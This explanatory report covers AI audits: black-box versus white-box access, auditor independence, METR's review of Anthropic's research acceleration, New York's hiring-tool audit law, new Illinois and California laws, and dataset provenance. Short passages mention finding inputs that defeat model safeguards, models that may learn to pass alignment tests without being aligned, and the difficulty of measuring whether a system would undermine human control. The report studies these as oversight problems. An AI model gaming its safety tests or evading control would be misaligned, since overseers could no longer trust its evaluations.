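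For the risks that worry developers of the most advanced models, there is often no agreed list of criteria. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates such models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and the summary of the results had counted a missing answer as a "no". Yet METR agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A criterion audit would have needed a rule stating whether a company passes when its claim is probably true but its argument for it is poor.

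Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone could write good rules yet. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, examiners of these risks have to rely on judgement for now, and calling their work an audit may overstate how certain their conclusions can be.

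### What the auditor can see

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. An auditor who sends an input and records the output has direct evidence of how the system behaves, whereas code or training data gives only indirect evidence. The same test works on systems with different designs, reveals few trade secrets, and can cover situations that have not yet arisen, but it cannot show whether the developers followed good practice.

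*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With white-box access to the model's internal workings, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it easier to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Documents, code and internal test results help the auditor choose what to test and judge how carefully the company worked.

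| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The tool gives the same scores to matched applications from men and women | The developer tested for bias before release |
| White-box | The model's safeguards survive the auditor's attempts to train them away | Managers acted on the test results |
| Documents and staff | The company followed its own procedure for approving a release | The model behaves as the documents describe |

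Cen and Alur also accept that some claims need further evidence, so the two papers disagree less than it may seem. They doubt that auditors often need to see the whole process of building a model, because an audit tailored to one company's methods is hard to repeat at hundreds of others. That difficulty is a good reason to start with black-box tests for hiring tools, which many employers use for similar purposes, but a weaker reason when there are only a few developers and the possible harm is very large.

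A company that controls what the auditor sees can mislead the audit, whichever kind of access it grants.

Deeper access also creates risks for the company, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material that even they should not see, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary, which would somewhat weaken the conclusion.

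### Who pays the auditor

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can choose a more lenient one next time. The auditor knows this, and may soften a finding without being asked. Even examiners who take no fee can face similar pressure if they need the company's permission to continue. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

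Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which regulators have tried to control rather than remove. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies, and Britain's Financial Reporting Council has a similar role. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period when people move between auditing and the industry.

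Lam and colleagues list other remedies. Governments could choose the auditor, so that the company would still pay but could no longer reward leniency. They could also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, because a firm hoping for a large consulting contract has a reason to be lenient. Making auditors legally liable for false assurance would give them a reason to be careful, but it might also encourage conclusions too vague to be proved false. Some laws already include rules on auditor independence, and some American states have begun to regulate auditors.

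An AI audit is harder to supervise than a financial one when the auditor has to invent the method. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop, and a government body can inspect their work against those standards. Without such standards, a lenient AI audit may look like a reasonable difference of opinion. Supervisors also need to be checked. Lam and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, who calls this a "regress of mistrust", in which the public no longer has to trust companies but has to trust their auditors, who then need auditing too. Publishing the criteria and procedures helps, because readers can judge some of the work for themselves.

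### Auditors inside the company

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue for having auditors inside the company as well in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers whose work they check do not decide what the board hears. Banks and listed companies already have internal auditors. Because internal auditors can see confidential information throughout the year, they can in principle check more, and more often, than an external auditor.

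Audits could also cover areas that outside evaluators of AI models have mostly neglected. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers: the model, the technical systems around it, and the company's governance. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest because people find new ways around its safeguards. These tests also do nothing to stop someone from stealing the model's weights. Checks on access controls, monitoring and incident response stay valid for longer, and checks on who has the authority to stop a release stay valid longest.

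Internal auditors normally work for the company they examine, which is an obvious weakness. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent in-house head of audit could bring in outside specialists, which would add some independence while keeping the most sensitive information within a small group. Even so, internal audit mainly gives assurance to the board. A job applicant or a regulator has little reason to rely on it unless the company shares the findings or an outsider checks the auditors' work.

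### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Some companies point to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for dealing with them, check its own performance and correct problems. The certification body looks for evidence that the company does this within the part of the business the certificate covers.

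The standard doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or a maximum error rate. A certified company could follow its procedures fully by measuring its hiring tool's impact ratio every month, recording a result of 0.7 and starting work on the problem. Until the tool was fixed, applicants would face the same tool they would have faced without the certificate. A sound management system makes it more likely that someone will notice and correct a fault, but only tests of the model can show how it behaves now.

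### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels are meant for developers of "frontier" models, which are no more than about a year behind the most capable models.

| Level | What the auditor examines and assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
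| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company, relying less on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
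| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level describes how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is dangerously careless, and readers would have more reason to believe that conclusion than the same one from an AAL-1 audit.

Brundage and colleagues think neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for the upper two levels. To rule out deception, an auditor would need a way to confirm that the company had not left out an important model or test, without relying on the company's word or records and without exposing its secrets. Cryptographic proofs may eventually help with some of these claims, but Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects before anyone depends on them. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which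 it holds, so that it lapses automatically when one changes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had unusually good access but little freedom to show their evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

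METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews. METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists data on training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

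METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On the main published measurement, an index that combines scores on many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

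Access clearly affected the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had barely changed. That argument is much harder to defend given the scores of internal models. Black-box access to Anthropic's public products would therefore probably not have been enough.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more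 informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That threshold is the closest thing to a criterion in this case, and Anthropic had set it for itself. The main assessment covered how fast progress was and why. No answer would have counted as a failure, so the assessment was closer to an open-ended evaluation than to a criterion audit.

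METR's independence is harder to judge. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but accepts free access and tokens (credit for using their models). Gyges had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

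METR published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is some evidence that the social ties did not determine the result. The objection about authority remains, because METR could not stop Anthropic from refusing a request or ending the arrangement.

The greatest limitation was on what readers could check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz says the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from accelerating research further. METR had secured the right to disclose that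 there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than they learn from most confidential audits. But they have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators when the public can see only a redacted version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full assessment. A second team of evaluators with the same access could also examine the evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

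## What happens when the law requires an audit?

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Five months later, researchers looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

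### What New York leaves to the employer

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement when they screen applicants or staff seeking promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets that description if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way.

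Suppose one employer gives a résumé-scoring tool 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work experience 30 per cent each. This employer needs an audit. A second employer uses the same tool but gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each and experience 20 per cent. This employer doesn't need an audit because the score doesn't outweigh every other factor, although the tool has just as much influence on its decisions. Applicants cannot see these weights, and an employer can change them on legal advice.

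The law has other gaps. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The rules also cover a tool only if a computer helped to choose its inputs or their weights. *Auditing Work* (2024) points out that this excludes a tool whose designer deliberately set discriminatory weights by hand.

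Employers can also choose their auditor. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of qualified ones.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and lets an employer keep using a tool after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants in which one ratio falls below the familiar threshold of 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 52 per cent of white men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of those women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules also allow the auditor to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does. Leaving it out avoids the risk of reading too much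 into one person's result, but it means the audit provides no check for that group.

Employers that use a covered tool without an audit face a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* (2024), the study of 391 employers, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Vendors face no such fines, although they usually build and maintain the tools. *Auditing Work* attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to have their headquarters there.

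### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers. They searched for each employer's audit report and for the notice that should tell applicants about the tool. They found reports from 5 per cent of the employers and notices from 3 per cent.

The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders find no audit and cannot tell whether there should be one. It gives seven possible reasons, and only some of them involve breaking the law.

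| Why the students may have found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
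| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Not necessarily |

The possible compliance rates therefore vary widely. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 published audits would mean that 90 per cent of those 20 had complied. If 360 did, only 5 per cent would have complied. The researchers had no reliable estimate of how many employers use these tools, so they could not say which figure was closer to the truth.

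Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold, may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue. When the study appeared, no federal body had promised to protect employers that published audits under a local law. A discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fines. An employer might therefore stop using the tool, give it little enough weight in decisions that the law no longer applies, or break the law and hope that nobody notices.

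Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could be because the tools were fair or because employers hid their worse results.

The law is meant partly to inform applicants so they can avoid tools they distrust. An employer must give them ten business days' notice and let them request another selection process. But according to *Null Compliance*, the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. An applicant who objects to the software may have no option but to look for a different job. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

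### What auditors encountered

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews conducted between July and December 2023 with 16 auditors and other experts working under the law. It concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. One reason was that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered theirs exempt.

The city describes a less one-sided rule-making process. In December 2022, after hearing from employers, vendors and advocacy groups, it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", and it later broadened one part of the definition. Of the 46 comments in the last round of consultation, 13 came from civil society organisations, seven from developers of hiring systems and six from employment law firms. Labour unions hardly took part. Some of the researchers were among the civil society commenters, so they had already taken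 a side in the dispute over the rules.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The employer must ensure that an audit takes place, but the vendor may hold the records, and auditors met resistance from both. The rules partly address this by letting several employers share one audit of the same tool, provided each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

Sharing an audit among employers makes it cheaper and gives the auditor more data, but it can hide a serious problem at one company. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to each of ten employers. At nine of them, the tool selects 40 men and 40 women. At the tenth, it selects 40 men and 20 women. The shared audit would show that the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5, but that employer could lawfully publish the 0.95. The difference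 might arise because the tenth employer hires for another kind of job, and DCWP allows employers hiring for different kinds of jobs to share an audit.

Interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played. The law requires only a report, so an auditor who wants to help a client fix a biased tool has to offer that as a separate service.

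Auditing firms have responded to the law in different ways. Lam and colleagues turned it into a list of fixed criteria, but they drew on their own experience as well as the legal text, because they think a purely mathematical test cannot capture how an algorithm affects people. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate the minimum tests. Either approach could probably satisfy the city, and an applicant who saw only the ratios might not know which one the employer had chosen.

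### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that there had been few (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

A low number of complaints doesn't show that employers are complying. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. If an employer has published nothing, applicants are unlikely to know that it uses a tool, let alone the tool's name.

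In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

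DCWP had also reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them, but the large gap suggests that DCWP had not looked carefully. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

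The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only companies that had made some visible effort to comply. The 17 potential violations are evidence about the quality of published audits, but not about how many employers failed to publish a required one.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to direct complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations nobody had reported, or to fully investigate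 those the Comptroller had found.

Those refusals leave the problem of missing audits largely unsolved. Only someone who can question an employer and see its records can tell whether it is exempt or evading the law. *Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP may enforce the law proactively.

The city's approach may have changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, increased DCWP's budget and staff, and that the agency gained a research division that can support complex investigations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported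 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them, but a law firm has a commercial reason to warn clients about new risks. DCWP also wants to pursue personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so the extra staff will make little difference to hiring audits unless some of them look for employers that have not published an audit.

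### How other states regulate hiring tools

Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws on AI in hiring, and neither copied New York's compulsory audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that since January 2026 it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. The law also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected trait such as race. Employers must tell their staff when they use AI for these decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

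Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. An employer must disclose the tool's name and purpose, what personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for rejecting someone. If an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.

This changes the incentive that may have discouraged publication in New York. A Connecticut employer that tests its tool and fixes the problems it finds has useful evidence to show a court. In Illinois, a biased tool can violate the law whether or not the employer has an audit. But both approaches depend more on someone bringing a case, and rejected applicants rarely know how the tool rated other people.

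### Illinois and the largest AI developers

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

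The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it requires audits of developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Cooley (2026), the law may mark a shift from self-reported compliance to outside verification. Each developer must also file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, so the state will have a list of companies that should have an audit, which New York City has never had. A developer could still fail to file, but a company of that size is much harder to hide than how much weight an employer gives a résumé score.

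The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the main duty, which is to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes its own framework, it has some control over what the auditor can hold it to. An auditor can check a promise to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons and not to release any that exceeds a stated score, but cannot check a promise to "take appropriate precautions". If the state accepts vague frameworks, a careless developer could pass its audit.

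The companies also had some influence on the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended it after hearing concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. The amendments clarified who may conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect trade secrets. Companies know better than legislators which audits are practical, but they also have an interest in keeping them easy.

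According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a larger one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a member of the public who thinks an audit is inadequate cannot sue under it.

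### California's voluntary system

California has focused on the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to CIO Dive, Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks.

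The second law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise and conflicts of interest, and must set up a procedure for suspending an organisation that misleads it or does poor work. The companies being assessed may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

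The law does not require any company to have an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still want an audit because, if someone sues it over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit that meets the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Designated organisations have to report each year on their methods, governance and funding. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish their conclusions about a particular AI system, so the public may learn how an organisation works without learning anything about the products it examined.

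The table compares the three audit laws.

| | New York City | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool | Large developers of the most advanced models | Nobody |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with the act | AI risks and the controls that state law requires |
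| Who may do it | Any independent auditor | A qualified independent third party | Organisations the state designates |
| What becomes public | A summary of the results | Audit results, with protection for trade secrets | Criteria for designating auditors |
| Largest fine | $1,500 per violation, repeated daily | $3 million per repeat violation | None for going without an audit |
| Starting date | July 2023 | January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 |

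### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU requires outside audits in some areas but not for most hiring software. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk and requires the provider to carry out a "conformity assessment" before selling it. Under Article 43, the provider does this itself by checking its own documents and quality controls against the act's requirements.

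An outside body has a larger role in assessing biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. Medical devices and some other products also go through the outside checks that existing product laws require. A company that makes a hiring tool assesses the tool itself, which ISO would call a first-party audit. This assessment is broader than New York's ratios and includes risk management, data quality and human oversight, but applicants have to trust the company. A government inspector may examine the company's documents later.

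### A profession or a certificate

Supporters of mandatory audits expect them to create a market in which auditors gain experience and good methods spread, as happened in accounting. New York's law did create a market, and it made public some information about hiring tools that employers would probably have kept private. *Auditing Work* also cites research in other fields suggesting that independent auditors tend to do better work than internal ones.

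The pessimistic view is that companies will buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law. The 17 potential violations support this, because the employers had published audits and the city had already reviewed them. So does the shared audit, in which the tenth employer could comply without anyone examining its own ratio. But New York is a poor test of mandatory auditing in general. *Auditing Work* points out that third-party audits in finance and environmental regulation rely on published results, professional standards and a body that deals with malpractice. New York requires publication but has no such standards or body.

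Illinois and California each supply something that New York lacks, but the first Illinois auditors may start work before California has designated any organisations. Illinois developers need audits from January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for finishing its designation criteria. Developers could then settle on auditors and methods that a later supervisor would have to challenge.

Neither side yet has good evidence that a legal mandate changes how companies behave. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The best evidence that audits can have consequences is still the improvement that followed *Gender Shades*, an audit that no law required and that tested named products on the same photographs. New York's employers publish their results on separate websites, often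 about different applicants and jobs, and the city keeps no central collection. To learn whether audits are working, a regulator could require employers to submit every report, and their reasons for claiming an exemption, to a public database, and could then check a random sample of both.

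## What records show where training data came from?

A developer may know which datasets it used without knowing who wrote the text in them or what terms govern its use. Suppose a teacher explains fractions on her website, with a note that gives her name and lets anyone copy the page for non-commercial purposes. The page can go through seven steps on its way into a language model, and each step can remove information about its origin.

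1. Crawling. A program called a crawler downloads the page. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. The archive keeps the address and the date, but a web address does not show who wrote the page.
2. Filtering. Software strips out menus and other clutter and discards pages that look low in quality. The teacher's name and her conditions may go with the clutter.
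3. Removing duplicates. If another site has copied the page, the software may keep the copy and delete the original. The surviving address then leads to the wrong person.
4. Packaging. Someone publishes the remaining text as a dataset. If they leave out the addresses, nobody can easily trace a passage back to its page.
5. Relicensing. Whoever uploads the dataset chooses a licence label for all of it, which can hide the teacher's ban on commercial use.
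6. Mixing. A developer combines the dataset with others and may describe the result only as "public web data", which conceals which datasets it used and in what proportions.
7. Training. The text changes the model's weights, but the weights contain no list of sources.

By the last step, an outsider usually relies on what the developer wrote down. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have their training data declared in the site's standard format.

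### Datasheets and standard fields

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets as a remedy in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, its suitable uses, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The full list of questions, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces, also covers who funded the dataset and how much the data collectors were paid. Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

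*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators of public datasets documented the data's uses and purpose most fully, and how they had collected and processed it least. A developer could therefore learn what a dataset was good for without learning how the teacher's page got into it.

Datasheets are also meant for people to read one at a time, while a developer may combine hundreds of datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed standard fields that software can read. The law firm Slaughter and May lists the eight fields the alliance first proposed. They record where the data came from, how it has changed, who has legal rights in it, how its creators protected privacy, when and how they produced it, what type of data it is, and what people may use it for. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 member companies wrote the first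 full version, published in July 2024, and that a committee at the standards body OASIS took over the work. The committee released a draft for public comment in May 2026 (OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026)).

There is little evidence yet on how well the fields work. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) says that the company approved datasets faster when it tested the standards. But it gives no figures, and IBM had helped write the standards and changed its technology and procedures at the same time as the test. IBM also suggested that creators name the tool they used to protect privacy instead of stating whether the data was anonymised, because legal definitions of anonymisation vary. This would help auditors, who could check whether the creators had run the tool. Without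 such checks, auditors have to rely on what the creators wrote in the form.

### What a hash proves

A version identifier shows which edition of a dataset a developer used. Common Crawl's CC-MAIN-2025-38, for example, refers to one particular crawl. But somebody could alter the files and keep the old label. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents, can reveal the change. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different hash, and with a secure method, nobody can realistically make a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes a dataset's hash today, an auditor can recalculate it next year to check that the data is unchanged.

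A pirated copy of a book file has the same hash as a licensed copy, so a matching hash does not show consent. It also does not show who wrote the file, whether its licence label is correct, or whether the developer used it to train a model. Even a small edit changes the hash, so a cropped photograph no longer matches the original. Perceptual hashes, which change little when a picture changes little, can find such copies, but they can also match two different pictures that look alike.

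### How outsiders found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public dataset of more than 5.8 billion entries that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023), the non-profit that made it, said it took the entries from Common Crawl and supplied links, not the images themselves. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known child sexual abuse images. The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances by comparing hashes and analysing images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported.

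LAION had filtered the dataset for such material before releasing it, but its filters missed these images. The researchers could find them because the list of links was public. If a company had kept the same list secret, the researchers could have tested only the pictures its model produced.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a corrected version eight months later. Two child protection organisations, in Britain and Canada, supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links (LAION, 2024). LAION compared these, and others from Stanford, with hashes of its own images, which it had calculated in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link. It found 2,236 matches and removed them without opening any links.

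LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound, and many of those links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to images that LAION's partners had listed by July 2024, because hash matching cannot identify images that aren't on a list.

LAION advised people who still had the old dataset to compare it with the new one and delete any entries missing from the new one. They could not tell from the comparison which links were illegal, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries. Deleting the entries did not change models that developers had already trained.

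### Missing and wrong licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a group of AI researchers and legal experts, was the most extensive audit of training datasets at the time. It covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used in post-training. The group gathered the licences listed for each dataset on three websites, then looked for one that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, the group recorded the strictest conditions.

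| Website | No licence listed | Listing too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 31 per cent, so many creators had chosen a licence that the websites did not show. The two columns overlap because a listing also counted as too permissive if it omitted a restrictive licence. Of the 432 datasets that the researchers classed as non-commercial or academic only, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Mahari and colleagues think people often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

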